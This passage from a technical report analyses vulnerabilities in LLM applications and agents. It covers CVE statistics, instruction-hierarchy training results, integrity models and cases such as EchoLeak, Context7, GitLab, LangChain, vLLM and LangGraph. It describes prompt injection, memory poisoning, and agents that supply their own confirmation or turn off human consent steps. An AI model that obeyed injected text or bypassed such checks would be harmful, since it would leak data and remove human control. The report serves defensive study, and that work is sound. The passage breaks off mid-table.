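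Vulnerabilities that need a model therefore make up 1.4% of all the records, or 35% of those the researchers considered relevant to language models. Neither percentage represents agent software in general. The 230 components include general deep-learning and computing frameworks, which lower the first figure. The researchers also left doubtful cases out of the in-the-loop group, so 41 is a cautious count. Ma and colleagues report a similarly small number for an earlier dataset, in which only 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities in the language-model supply chain require a model to take part.

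### How severe they are, and how hard to repair

The 41 vulnerabilities are unusually severe. Of these, 51.2% are rated critical, which in CVSS means a score of at least 9. By comparison, about 20% of GitHub's advisories are critical, calculated from the severity counts that Shifat and colleagues give.

It is unclear how much worse the in-the-loop group is, because Ma and colleagues give two sets of figures. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, critical cases are 15.5% more common in this group than among LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 30.3% more common than among conventional ones. In the body, the differences are 28.8% and 35.1%. If these are percentage points, the critical share of LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities is either about 36% or about 22%. The in-the-loop group also has only 41 cases. If they were a random sample, the true share of critical ones could plausibly be anywhere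 from about 37% to 66%, so chance could account for much of the 15.5% difference.

Part of the difference also comes from the types of flaw. Twenty of the 41 let an attacker run code or expressions, and such flaws get high CVSS scores wherever they occur. Under the formula used earlier for PraisonAI, a flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can use it over a network to gain full control without a login or a user's help. A fairer test would compare code injection through a model with code injection in other software. The published comparison shows that the known flaws involving models are often of a dangerous type, but it cannot show that a model makes a given flaw worse.

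Ma's team also tested whether automated agents could repair the vulnerabilities, using five repair agents with four models each. They checked whether each patch stopped the attack and its variants, and whether the software still worked. Across the 20 combinations, the average first-attempt success rate was 10.8% lower than for other vulnerabilities. Sixteen combinations repaired nothing in at least one of three categories: generated queries, tool actions and unsafe display. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests.

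An application built to run model-written code can't refuse to run it, and two failures from the study show how hard it is to keep such an application both secure and working. In one, an agent wrapped a model-written database query in a standard library function but let the database run whatever the query contained. In the other, an agent restricted model-written charting code so tightly that ordinary charts stopped working.

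A repair agent's success depends heavily on the model behind it. On a different set of 101 vulnerabilities, 28 of them related to prompts, the agent OpenHands repaired 9 with GPT-4o and 54 with the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. Among the 28 prompt-related vulnerabilities, the number repaired rose from 1 to 8. Stronger models have appeared since then, so these success rates are probably out of date. The gap between prompt-related flaws and the rest may last longer, but this experiment can't show whether it will.

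Human programmers also release incomplete repairs. Wang and colleagues found fixes for 300 of their 529 vulnerabilities, and 24 of those fixes did not work, which led to 34 further vulnerabilities. In one case, developers blocked model-written code that contained certain patterns, but an attacker could get past the patch with code that avoided those patterns.

### Missing authentication in the counts

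Missing authentication (CWE-306), the type of flaw found in PraisonAI, appears less often in the records than injection. It is not among the ten most frequent CWE numbers in the 295 GitHub advisories, so it occurred at most 11 times, the count for tenth place. Shifat and colleagues found at least six cases in the annotated sample of 100, which is a larger share. Chance could easily have produced that difference, so it is little evidence that the weakness is more typical of software built around language models than of the wider set.

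The earlier records contain even fewer cases. Wang and colleagues attribute 65 of their 529 vulnerabilities (12.3%) to improper access control, although the entries for that category in their table add up to 76. Most of these entries concern privileges and authorization, such as letting a user open another organization's data. Missing authentication has no entry of its own, presumably because the team grouped weaknesses with fewer than five cases under "Others."

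These low numbers may reflect reporting practices as much as the security of the software. Wang's team points out that many frameworks are designed on the assumption that they will run in a secure local environment, while a significant number of users put them on open networks without adequate access controls. A developer who considers a missing login the user's responsibility has little reason to request a CVE number for it. One project can therefore record a missing login as a vulnerability while another mentions it only as a deployment warning in its documentation.

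### Why the studies differ

A fourth study, *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* by Shen, Dai, Zhang and Yang (2025), focuses on agents. According to Ma and colleagues' comparison, it covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 components, with 60 CWE numbers and 159 patches. The study also defines a category for model output that reaches a tool, which is narrower than LLM-in-the-loop because it excludes output that an application only displays.

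| Study | Source of the records | Period | Vulnerabilities | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifat and colleagues | GitHub advisories | January 2025 to January 2026 | 295 | Mentions a term related to language models |
| Ma and colleagues | Three databases, for components listed on huntr | 2023 to 2025 | 116, of which 41 need a model | Researchers judged it relevant to language models |
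| Wang and colleagues | huntr, public databases and security companies | January 2023 to October 2024 | 529 | Belongs to language-model infrastructure |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 components | 2023 to 2025 | 221 | Affects the components of agent applications |

Ma's team covered a longer period and more components than Wang's, yet accepted about a fifth as many vulnerabilities. The periods overlap, so the main reason must be that Ma's team was stricter about what counts as related to language models, not that software became safer. Wang's team counts a flaw in a tool that tracks training experiments as a flaw in the language model supply chain, whatever the attack involves.

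Other apparent disagreements come from differences in labeling. Path traversal makes up a quarter of Wang's vulnerabilities (130 of 529), but CWE-22, the general CWE number for it, appears on only 6% of Shifat's advisories. Wang's total combines five CWE numbers for different forms of path traversal. CWE-22 alone accounts for 43 of Wang's cases, or 8%, which is close to Shifat's figure.

About 80% of the entries in Shifat's table had a fix, compared with 57% of Wang's vulnerabilities, likely because the reports came from different sources. Maintainers often announce a flaw on GitHub together with the version that fixes it, while a bounty platform may publish a report before any fix exists.

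None of these datasets is a random sample of the flaws in language-model software. Two-thirds of the records that Wang and colleagues labeled came from huntr, which pays people to find flaws in listed projects. Four projects, AnythingLLM, Lunary, MLflow and PaddlePaddle, account for a third of the 529 vulnerabilities. They may have been less secure than others, or they may have attracted more bounty hunters. All four studies also concentrate on open-source components and miss the flaws in companies' private applications. The counts can show that a type of flaw exists and recurs across products, but not how likely a particular agent is to have it.

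### Where researchers have looked

Academic research on agent security has a different focus. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and sorted them by the part of the agent under attack. A paper could belong to several groups:

- The perception layer, which receives input, appears in 56 papers (66%).
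- The "brain" layer, which reasons and plans, appears in 35 (41%).
- The interaction layer, which exchanges messages with other agents and outside systems, appears in 24 (28%).
- The action layer, which runs tools and code, appears in 4 (4.7%).

By contrast, in 34 of LiLCVE's 41 in-the-loop vulnerabilities, the model's output becomes code, a query or a tool's action, all of which belong to the action layer. Hossain and colleagues attribute the research pattern to convenience. Anyone with access to a model can test a malicious prompt, but testing an attack on tools requires a complete agent with a realistic environment. Ready-made test sets for prompt injection also existed earlier. The reviewers found no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escape, in which code breaks out of the isolated environment meant to contain it.

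The 4.7% figure is probably too low. The review's table of vulnerability types cites nine works under the action layer, which would be 11% of the papers. The reviewers also classify an attack by where it begins. An injected prompt that leads an agent to run malicious code can therefore count as perception-layer research, while a vulnerability database would record the same attack as code injection. Some of the apparent neglect of the action layer comes from this difference in classification.

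Research attention should not exactly match the number of recorded flaws. Prompt injection deserves more basic research because, unlike most injection into an interpreter, it still has no complete fix. The shortage of research on defenses is more worrying. The review counts 47 papers on attacks and weaknesses but only 12 on defenses, and few of those defenses address what an agent can do after an attack on its input has succeeded.

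### Improper output handling after its demotion

The records also partly test OWASP's decision to rank improper output handling last in its 2026 list. That entry covers four of the five categories in LiLCVE (generated code, generated queries, unsafe display and unsafe parsing), which account for 34 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The other seven, in which the model chooses a tool or its arguments, are closer to excessive agency.

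Ma and colleagues report severity only for all 41 cases together, and 21 of those are critical. Even if all seven tool-action cases are critical, at least 14 of the other 34 must be too. That is 41%, about double the proportion in the GitHub advisories, so last place is hard to justify on severity alone.

Frequency also suggests that improper output handling should rank higher in the 2026 OWASP list. It was the sixth most common OWASP label in the annotated GitHub sample, ahead of poisoning, vector weaknesses, system prompt leakage and misinformation, which all rank above it in the 2026 list, one of them under a new name. The comparison with misinformation is unfair, however, because a false answer is rarely a flaw in a package and seldom gets an advisory. The list also has to serve everyone who builds on language models, including developers of the many applications that only display text,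 where running generated code is not a danger.

The overlap between categories is a better argument for OWASP's ranking. Of the 12 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labeled as improper output handling, they also labeled 10 as prompt injection and 8 as excessive agency, which rank first and third in the new list. A team that works through those two entries would find most of the same cases. It might still choose the wrong fix, because filtering prompts and removing a few permissions would leave the interpreter able to run whatever the model writes. For an application that executes model output, as Langroid did, improper output handling belongs near the top of the list.

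## Loss of integrity in instructions, retrieved text and memory

An attacker can run code through an application that executes model output, but must first influence what the model writes, usually by getting text into the prompt. Once that text directs the assistant, the assistant has lost system integrity, even if nobody has edited the standing instructions or logged in under a false name.

### Why a prompt has no parameterized query

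A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats. In the support assistant's prompt, the company's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's ticket are all parts of this sequence, and any of them can affect each new token.

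The online shop can completely fix the flaw in its order page by using a parameterized query. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the order number, and the database determines the command's structure from that text alone. The program sends the customer's input separately, and the database only compares it with stored order numbers. If a customer enters an SQL command, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

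In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries. A language model doesn't distinguish between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. The article gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that sentence as an instruction, since nothing in how it works guarantees that it will treat the sentence as information about the candidate.

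Applications label the parts of a chat model's prompt with special markers that show whether each part comes from the system, the user or a tool. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has merely learned to give them weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites an attack in which forged markers made a tool's output look more privileged than it was. MITRE advises developers to keep such markup out of user input. This stops exact forgeries, but not a plain sentence that claims to come from the administrator.

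David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy." Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only make confusion less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. Filters that block known phrases are a weak defense, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

### Training models to rank their sources

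The main reply to this argument is that a model can learn which source to follow when two of them conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the ranking that OpenAI uses: system messages first, then the developer, then the user, then the output of tools. They define it with sets of acceptable responses. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the i-th source, counting down from the most trusted. For each source in turn:

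Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can follow both instructions, so the model disregards the user's.

Under this definition, a malicious instruction remains valid if it contradicts no other instruction. Suppose a ticket asks the assistant to add another customer's phone number to its reply, and neither the company nor the employee has mentioned phone numbers. A response can satisfy the company, the employee and the ticket at once, so the ticket's instruction is valid under the formula. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses a stricter definition that suits agents better, in which tool output supplies information for the user's task but has no authority to issue new instructions, whether or not they conflict with others.

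Guo's team trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple conflicts that a short program could grade, while a second model continually generated new attacks. They then paid 127 people to attack the trained model, with a bounty for success. The attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%.

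These are large reductions, but the red-teamers worked on the same types of task the team had used in training. The trained model's score rose from 44% to 100% on an OpenAI test with a fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the outside benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The team also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacking model's success rate kept rising as training continued. An attacker can likewise make repeated attempts through a public ticket form, though repeated attempts would not help against a parameterized query.

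The broadest recent measurements come from McCauley and colleagues, who work at the security company HiddenLayer. In July 2026 they reported tests of 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, models kept to the system's rules against a conflicting user 84.6% of the time, but kept to the user's task against text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. The second figure matters more for the support assistant, which reads tickets through a tool. It breaks down as follows:

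| What the model should preserve | Example of what injected text may attempt | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on disclosure | Reveal details of another ticket | 80.3% |
| Limits on actions | Close other tickets | 77.7% |
| Limits on a tool's arguments and targets | Change the target of a permitted call | 76.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness | Misreport what the source says | 66.7% |
| The user's task | Skip a required step | 66.6% |
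| Format and language | Answer in another language | 49.8% |

Within these groups, models resisted instructions to close other tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to misrepresent a source only 45.4% of the time. A hijacked support assistant may therefore be more likely to give the employee a false summary than to take a forbidden action. The employee might then approve a refund with a valid login and full authority, so permission checks would not detect the problem.

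Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction in the tool tests, and GPT 5.4 resisted 97.2%, but Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4%. A detailed warning in the system prompt raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen hardly improved. The attacks came from fixed templates and did not adapt to the model, so a model with a perfect score could still fail against a persistent human attacker. In some tests a model could also pass by refusing the request, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

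Developers also learn little from a failure rate about what to repair. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three errors: the model may misidentify an instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly but then fail to act on that decision. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-ranked request, even with a benign system instruction in place.

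The evidence supports both sides because they make different claims. Training makes injection fail much more often, but David C points out that it tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one, so even a high success rate is not a guarantee. A 97% success rate may be good enough for an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check, but it would not be for one that could expose a customer database with a single mistake.

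### Biba's rule and the level of a mixed prompt

Biba's integrity model, an older model from computer security, is a way to reason about trusted programs that read untrusted data. It assigns levels to programs and data. In its strict form, a program may not read data below its own level ("no read down") or change data above it ("no write up"). *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the rule that tool output must not override the platform's safety rules as a "no write up" constraint on language models.

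The first prohibition would keep the support assistant from opening tickets at all. The model's low-water-mark form is more practical. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. For a prompt, this gives

I(context) = min(I(source 1), …, I(source n))

For example, the company's standing instructions might have level 3, the employee's request level 2 and the customer's ticket level 1. Before the assistant opens the ticket, its context has level min(3, 2) = 2, and it may do whatever the employee may do. Afterwards the context has level min(3, 2, 1) = 1, and the assistant may do only what a customer could do through the public form. Adding more trusted text cannot raise the level, because the minimum still includes the ticket's level.

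The NCSC article gives nearly the same rule in plain language and credits an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. In the Supabase demonstration, this rule would have removed the assistant's access to the sensitive tables as soon as it read the attacker's ticket.

It would also have stopped the assistant from doing useful work. A customer cannot set a ticket's priority, so an assistant at level 1 cannot either. The designer has to allow narrow exceptions, for example by letting the assistant propose one of four priorities for the employee to confirm. A malicious ticket can then cause at most a wrong proposal. Information-flow systems can attach such levels in ordinary code, so the limits don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

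Numbered levels are too simple when two customers are involved, because neither ranks above the other. If the assistant reads a ticket from each, the context should keep only the permissions both customers share. If each customer may open only their own account, the assistant may open neither. An assistant that handles a batch of tickets in one prompt would soon have almost no permissions left, which is a good reason to process them separately.

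An application that relies on ranking treats the mixed context as if it were as reliable as its most trusted source, whereas the low-water-mark rule assumes that the least trusted source may have taken control. Ranking keeps the assistant more useful, but the application then depends on the success rates above.

### A document read now

The simplest route for malicious instructions is a document that the agent reads during the current task. MoviePilot, an open-source program whose agent can browse web pages and read torrent data, had such a vulnerability (CVE-2026-77931, published in October 2026). According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, instructions in that content could lead the model to run operating-system commands with administrator rights. Running model output as commands is a separate problem, but the failed safeguard is relevant here.

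MoviePilot blocked a list of dangerous commands but had a setting to confirm that one should run anyway. The model could supply that confirmation itself as part of the tool call, so an attacker whose text influenced the model's output could influence the confirmation too. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools had a related flaw until August 2026, which let a crafted prompt turn off the step that asked a person for consent. Both programs let a low-integrity context make a decision that belonged to a person. A confirmation is only useful if it reaches the application by a path that the model cannot write to.

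### A record retrieved later

In the second route, the attacker leaves text where the application will find it later. Many assistants search a mailbox or a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. The attacker does not need to be present then, and the user may never have seen the text.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes it only as command injection that allowed an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network. According to a social-media post on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, which is weaker evidence, the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question and the retrieval system adds it to the context. The email then directs the search instead of just being searched, which is a loss of instruction integrity. The attack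 harms the company by leaking its confidential information.

Published scores differ on whether integrity was lost. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives Microsoft's score of 9.3, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. Intruder lists a score of 7.5, with the same confidentiality rating but no integrity impact. The integrity rating accounts for 0.7 of the 1.8-point difference. The rest is because Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond what the vulnerable component controls.

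Either integrity rating is defensible for stored data, since the attacker mainly wanted to read it, but neither really describes an assistant that has begun following an outsider's instructions. A team that relied on the second score might tighten access to documents but still let attackers insert text into the prompt.

The weakness labels are no more helpful, because a search for CWE-1427, which specifically covers prompts, would miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known examples of the attack. Microsoft's record now uses CWE-74, the broad class of injection flaws, and an older copy in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has CWE-77, command injection. CWE-1427 had been available for almost seven months when Microsoft published the record. GCVE's page showed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's incident response center, showed 29 a month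 later.

The low-water-mark rule would help against EchoLeak only if the application also applied it to outgoing data, to restrict where the answer can go. By the time the stranger's email lowers the context's integrity level, confidential documents may already be in the same prompt, in which case blocking further searches would be too late.

Context7, a service that supplies library documentation to coding agents through MCP, let users write custom instructions for AI agents. A vulnerability, CVE-2026-75130, allowed an attacker to use this feature to store malicious instructions. When a developer's agent later made an ordinary request for documentation, it received these instructions too. According to GCVE, they could make the agent send credentials to the attacker and delete files. Filtering retrieved data for instructions is of little use here, because legitimate entries also contain them.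 The application needs to check who wrote each entry and whose agents that person is authorized to instruct.

### A memory obeyed in another session

In memory poisoning, the agent stores the attacker's text, or its own summary of it, and treats it as reliable in a later session. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that the company has agreed to refund all the customer's purchases without approval. The assistant sets the correct priority and saves a note about the refund arrangement. Three weeks later the customer asks for a refund in an ordinary message, and the assistant finds its note and prepares the payment.

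The false claim came from a ticket at level 1, but the assistant wrote it in its notes during the first session. If the application treats those notes as internal records at level 3, the assistant can rely on the claim in the second session as if the company had made it. The new ticket still lowers the context to level 1, so an application that enforces the rule would block the payment. But if the employee instead asks for a list of customers with special arrangements, the context contains no ticket, and its level is min(3, 2, 3) = 2. The false claim then appears in an answer that the application treats as being as reliable as the employee's request.

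A note should therefore inherit the level of the context that produced it. The calculation becomes min(3, 2, 1) = 1, and the application can warn the employee that the answer depends on a customer's unverified claim. Summarizing or rewording the text should not raise its level, because neither makes the claim more reliable. The application could also apply "no write up" and prevent a context that contains ticket text from writing to trusted memory. This is safer, but the assistant would not retain useful facts from any ticket.

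If notes inherit the integrity level of their source and the application loads its whole memory into each prompt, one note from a customer lowers the integrity level of every session, including those that never touch a ticket. Loading only the relevant notes, each with its own source and level, limits this problem. Recording the source also helps after an attack, because deleting the original ticket does not delete the notes derived from it. Without that record, someone would have to read the entire memory to find them.

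A public vulnerability in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source agent, is related to memory poisoning. According to CIRCL's page, the flaw is in a function of the agent's memory code that finds documents (CVE-2026-123653, November 2026). The record labels it CWE-1427 and CWE-349. CWE-349 covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, so it fits memory poisoning well because it describes the mixing and not only the later effect on the model. But the flaw is in how the agent loads documents, and the brief record does not show that the agent could save an attacker's claim as its own note and follow it later.

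### GitLab and commands in another user's name

In October 2026 GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and run automated jobs, disclosed a vulnerability in how it assembled the context for its AI agents. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert content into an agent's instructions and potentially trigger commands that the system would attribute to other users (CVE-2026-96893). GitLab found the flaw internally, and the GCVE record lists no known exploitation. GitLab fixed it in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2, which came out on October 12, according to Help Net Security's *GitLab admins urged to patch critical RCE flaw (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026).

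GitLab's products had earlier vulnerabilities of this type. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes one from 2024 in which prompt injection let an attacker run commands in a victim's automated pipeline. OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) describes how hidden prompts in comments on proposed code changes could leak confidential issues. OSV's *CVE-2026-15077* (2026) concerns an AI code reviewer that could expose information from projects the user had no right to see. GitLab fixed each flaw separately, and the later ones were in other features that also gave a model text from people with different permissions.

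The October vulnerability also undermines accountability. Suppose Alice writes text that enters the instructions of an agent working for Bob, and the agent runs a harmful command. The log correctly records that the command ran under Bob's account, but an investigator who relies on it will question the wrong person. Once such an attack is possible, someone who deliberately issued a harmful command can also blame injected text, and investigators cannot disprove that claim from the log alone.

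CVSS has no rating for the risk that an investigator could blame an innocent user. GitLab scored its vulnerability 7.3, with high impacts on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. PraisonAI's missing login has the same score, although exploiting it requires no account, while exploiting GitLab's flaw requires both an account and some action by another user.

Better records would restore some accountability. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. For GitLab's problem, the log would also need to record who wrote each passage in the prompt. An investigator could then see that the command ran under Bob's account and that Alice wrote the instruction to run it. The log would contain any confidential text the agent had read, so the company would have to restrict access to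 it as carefully as to the original data.

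## Model output and saved state that reach an interpreter

Alice's instruction could do harm under Bob's account only because some program executed text from the model. A program that carries out instructions it receives as text is an interpreter. Python, a database engine and an operating-system shell are all interpreters.

Suppose the support assistant gains a new feature. An employee asks how much the company has refunded a customer this year, the model writes a short calculation, and the framework runs it. A ticket in the same prompt contains an instruction to write something else. Between the ticket and the damage, ordinary code has four chances to intervene:

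- When the framework adds the ticket to the prompt, it can lower the context's integrity level, because a customer may now influence the output.
- When the model replies, the framework can check that the reply has the expected form, such as numbers and arithmetic signs.
- When the framework passes the text to an interpreter, it can limit the available operations, so that addition works but opening a file does not.
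- When the interpreter runs, the operating system can confine it, so that a successful attack finds little to steal or damage.

All four checks work the same way whatever the model writes.

### A calculator that could run any Python

LangChain is a widely used framework for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component had the model write Python for a calculation, then ran the code with Python's exec() function. According to OSV's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), prompt injection could make the component execute arbitrary code in versions through 0.0.131 (CVE-2023-29374). Arithmetic needs only a tiny part of Python, but exec() runs any program, and LangChain did not check the form of the model's reply or limit what the code could do. Langroid made a similar mistake two years later.

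The flaw described in cert.dk's *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023) has a severity score of 9.8, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The advisory lists it under CWE-74 (injection in general) and CWE-94 (code injection). CWE-1427, which is specific to prompts, did not yet exist.

Safety, a database of vulnerable packages, lists LangChain 0.0.142 as containing the fix. LLMMathChain later replaced exec() with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions, which is all a calculator needs to do. But Miggo's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr itself passed unchecked input to eval(), another Python function that can run code. A crafted formula could therefore still execute an attacker's code.

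The first repair had replaced a general interpreter with numexpr, a narrower one that itself contained a general interpreter. The developers of numexpr fixed this in version 2.8.5 by rejecting expressions that contain certain characters. A character filter is more defensible here than in most places, because ordinary arithmetic doesn't need the forbidden characters. LangChain released its own patch in version 0.0.308 and treats numexpr as an optional dependency, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023).

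### A file path chosen by the model

An attacker can also do harm without running code. The MCP server mcp-markdownify-server converts documents to Markdown, and one of its tools returns existing Markdown files. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025), in versions before 1.0.0 a crafted prompt could make this tool read any file on the server's machine. The tool passed the model's path to the file system without checking whether it led to a file the tool should return.

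Checking the argument's type would not have helped. Glama's *get-markdown-file*, an entry in an index of MCP tools, lists the argument as a string containing a file path, so the path to a private key would pass the check just as the path to meeting notes would.

OSV's record classifies the flaw as CWE-552 (files accessible to outsiders) and scores it 6.9 under CVSS 4.0. The record lists a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so its score, like EchoLeak's, reflects the harm to the stored data but not the hijacking of the assistant.

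The project's README, as reproduced by TypingMind, now describes two limits. The file name must have a Markdown extension, and the operator can restrict every tool that reads files to a list of directories. The directory list is stronger but optional. The extension requirement alone would protect a key file, but not the private notes that many people keep in Markdown.

Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an injected prompt makes a model call a flawed tool. An outsider can influence the tool's arguments this way whenever the model reads outside text. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where an outsider cannot call them directly, so their developers might reasonably have assumed that only the user would choose the arguments.

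### Code that ran before the tool call

vLLM is a program that runs language models on a server. When a model requests a tool, the request comes out as text, and a parser turns it into a structured call with a tool name and arguments. vLLM's parser for the model Qwen3-Coder used the tool's definition to find out whether an argument should be a number, a list or something else. If the definition gave no recognized type, the parser passed the argument to eval().

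According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), any logged-in user who could get the model to put code in an argument could run that code on the server (CVE-2025-9141). OSV says this worked only if the operator had turned on tool calling and selected this parser, and only for an argument without a recognized type.

The step that should have checked the form of the model's reply executed it instead. Requiring an employee to approve each tool call would not have prevented this, because the code ran before the application received the call. The code also ran on the model server, which may process prompts from many applications. eval() is far more powerful than this step requires. A parser that accepts only literal values, such as numbers, strings and lists, can rebuild an argument without running any code.

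Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* reports that the parser was added to vLLM in July 2025 and that a patch, version 0.10.1.1, was released on August 20, the day the flaw was publicly disclosed. It labels the flaw CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, because the parser rebuilt values from text. LLMMathChain also executed model-written text as Python, but its flaw is labeled code injection.

The vLLM flaw has a score of 8.8. Its losses are rated as high as LLMMathChain's, and it scores one point lower only because the attacker must log in. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* likewise rates the flaw as important but not critical because an attacker needs valid credentials. That reasoning applies to an attacker who sends requests directly to vLLM. In the support assistant, the company's application logs in to the model server, and the customer only writes a ticket. If the ticket could shape a tool's argument,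 the attacker would need no credentials. If the assistant also processed tickets automatically, without an employee starting it, the CVSS score would be 9.8.

### A query written entirely by the model

LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, let a model turn a user's question into SQL and ran the query in SQLite, a small database engine. Ma and colleagues describe how a malicious query could use SQLite's command for attaching another database to create arbitrary files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). This mainly compromises integrity, because the attacker can write where only the application should. Parameterized queries would not prevent this, because the model writes the whole command.

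One of the automated repair agents in the study tried to fix the flaw with a filter that blocked dangerous keywords. The filter also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach." LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, which lets an application allow or deny each action a query would perform. Their rule denies attaching a database and allows ordinary reads, however the query is worded.

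The study's other example is ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface that displayed model-written HTML without cleaning it (CVE-2024-3402). The repair agent added cleaning to the usual part of the program, but messages that already had a certain wrapper bypassed the new code. The developers restored the cleaning at the final display step, which every message passes through.

In both cases, the repair that worked is at the point where the program acts on the text, while the failed one is earlier. Putting a check there can take more work. Developers' patches for vulnerabilities that need a model changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for other flaws in language-model software. Even with SQLite's authorizer in place, an ordinary read can still return another customer's records.

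### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph, a framework for stateful agents from the makers of LangChain, saves an agent's state at each step as a checkpoint. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), an analysis from the security company Check Point, describes two flaws in this mechanism that together let an attacker run code on the server without involving the model.

An application can offer a function that returns an agent's past checkpoints, with a filter such as one for a single user. LangGraph sent the filter's values to SQLite as parameters, which is safe, but it inserted the field names directly into the query (CVE-2025-67644). Anyone who controlled a field name could change the query to add an invented row to its results.

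LangGraph then treated the invented row as a saved checkpoint and deserialized it. Checkpoints can use MessagePack, a format that lets developers add their own data types. LangGraph's code for those types loaded whichever Python function was named in the data and called it with an argument from the same data (CVE-2026-28277). An attacker could therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands.

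This attack can leave every stored checkpoint unchanged, because the forged row exists only in the results of one query, so comparing the database with a backup would not reveal the forgery. The application could have detected it by signing each checkpoint when saving it and verifying the signature before loading it, if the attacker could not obtain the key.

The Hacker News (2026) gives CVSS scores of 7.3 for the SQL injection and 6.8 for the deserialization flaw. Neither score is critical, but an attacker who combines the two flaws can take full control of the server. Because CVSS scores each vulnerability separately, a company that patches in order of score could reasonably leave both for later.

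The attack works only if the company hosts LangGraph itself, stores checkpoints in SQLite, and exposes the history function with a filter that users control. A third flaw (CVE-2026-27022) put field names into queries for Redis, another data store, in the same unsafe way and under equivalent conditions. Porat demonstrates code execution only for SQLite.

LangChain's managed service was not vulnerable because it stores checkpoints in PostgreSQL and does not use the SQLite or Redis code. This is not evidence that managed hosting is safer in general. Porat found a lesser problem in the PostgreSQL code too. The code inserted values such as the maximum number of rows directly into queries, on the assumption that they were whole numbers. Python does not enforce declared types when a program runs, so a caller could have supplied text. LangChain changed the code to pass these values as parameters.

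Check Point reported the three numbered flaws on November 19, 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite injection on December 10, which broke the attack chain, and the Redis injection on February 20, 2026. An attacker who found another way to supply a checkpoint could still have used the deserialization flaw until LangChain fixed it on March 5, 106 days after the report. Users need at least version 3.0.1 of the SQLite package, 1.0.2 of the Redis package and 1.0.10 of LangGraph itself.

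Express Computer reports that a compromised LangGraph server can expose keys for model services, past conversations, customer data and connected business systems. An attacker who can run code on the server can read the credentials directly and may keep that access after the conversation ends, whereas one who has only injected a prompt must work through the model and its tools.

### Why filters on command text fail

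Coding agents need a shell to build, test and install software. Many of them compare each command the model writes with a list of dangerous patterns and block the matches. This design is weak because a shell processes the text before running it, for example by replacing variables with their values, so the command it runs can differ from the one the filter checked. A longer list of patterns does not solve the problem, because the same command can be written in a great many ways.

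Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey that the security company published in June 2026, examined 11 open-source agents for this problem. The researchers took the filter out of each agent that had one and tested it with disguised commands. They then ran live attacks in which the agent read malicious instructions in a file or a tool's response. Ten of the 11 agents left a way for such an attack to run a destructive command, but they did so for different reasons:

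| Design | Agents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
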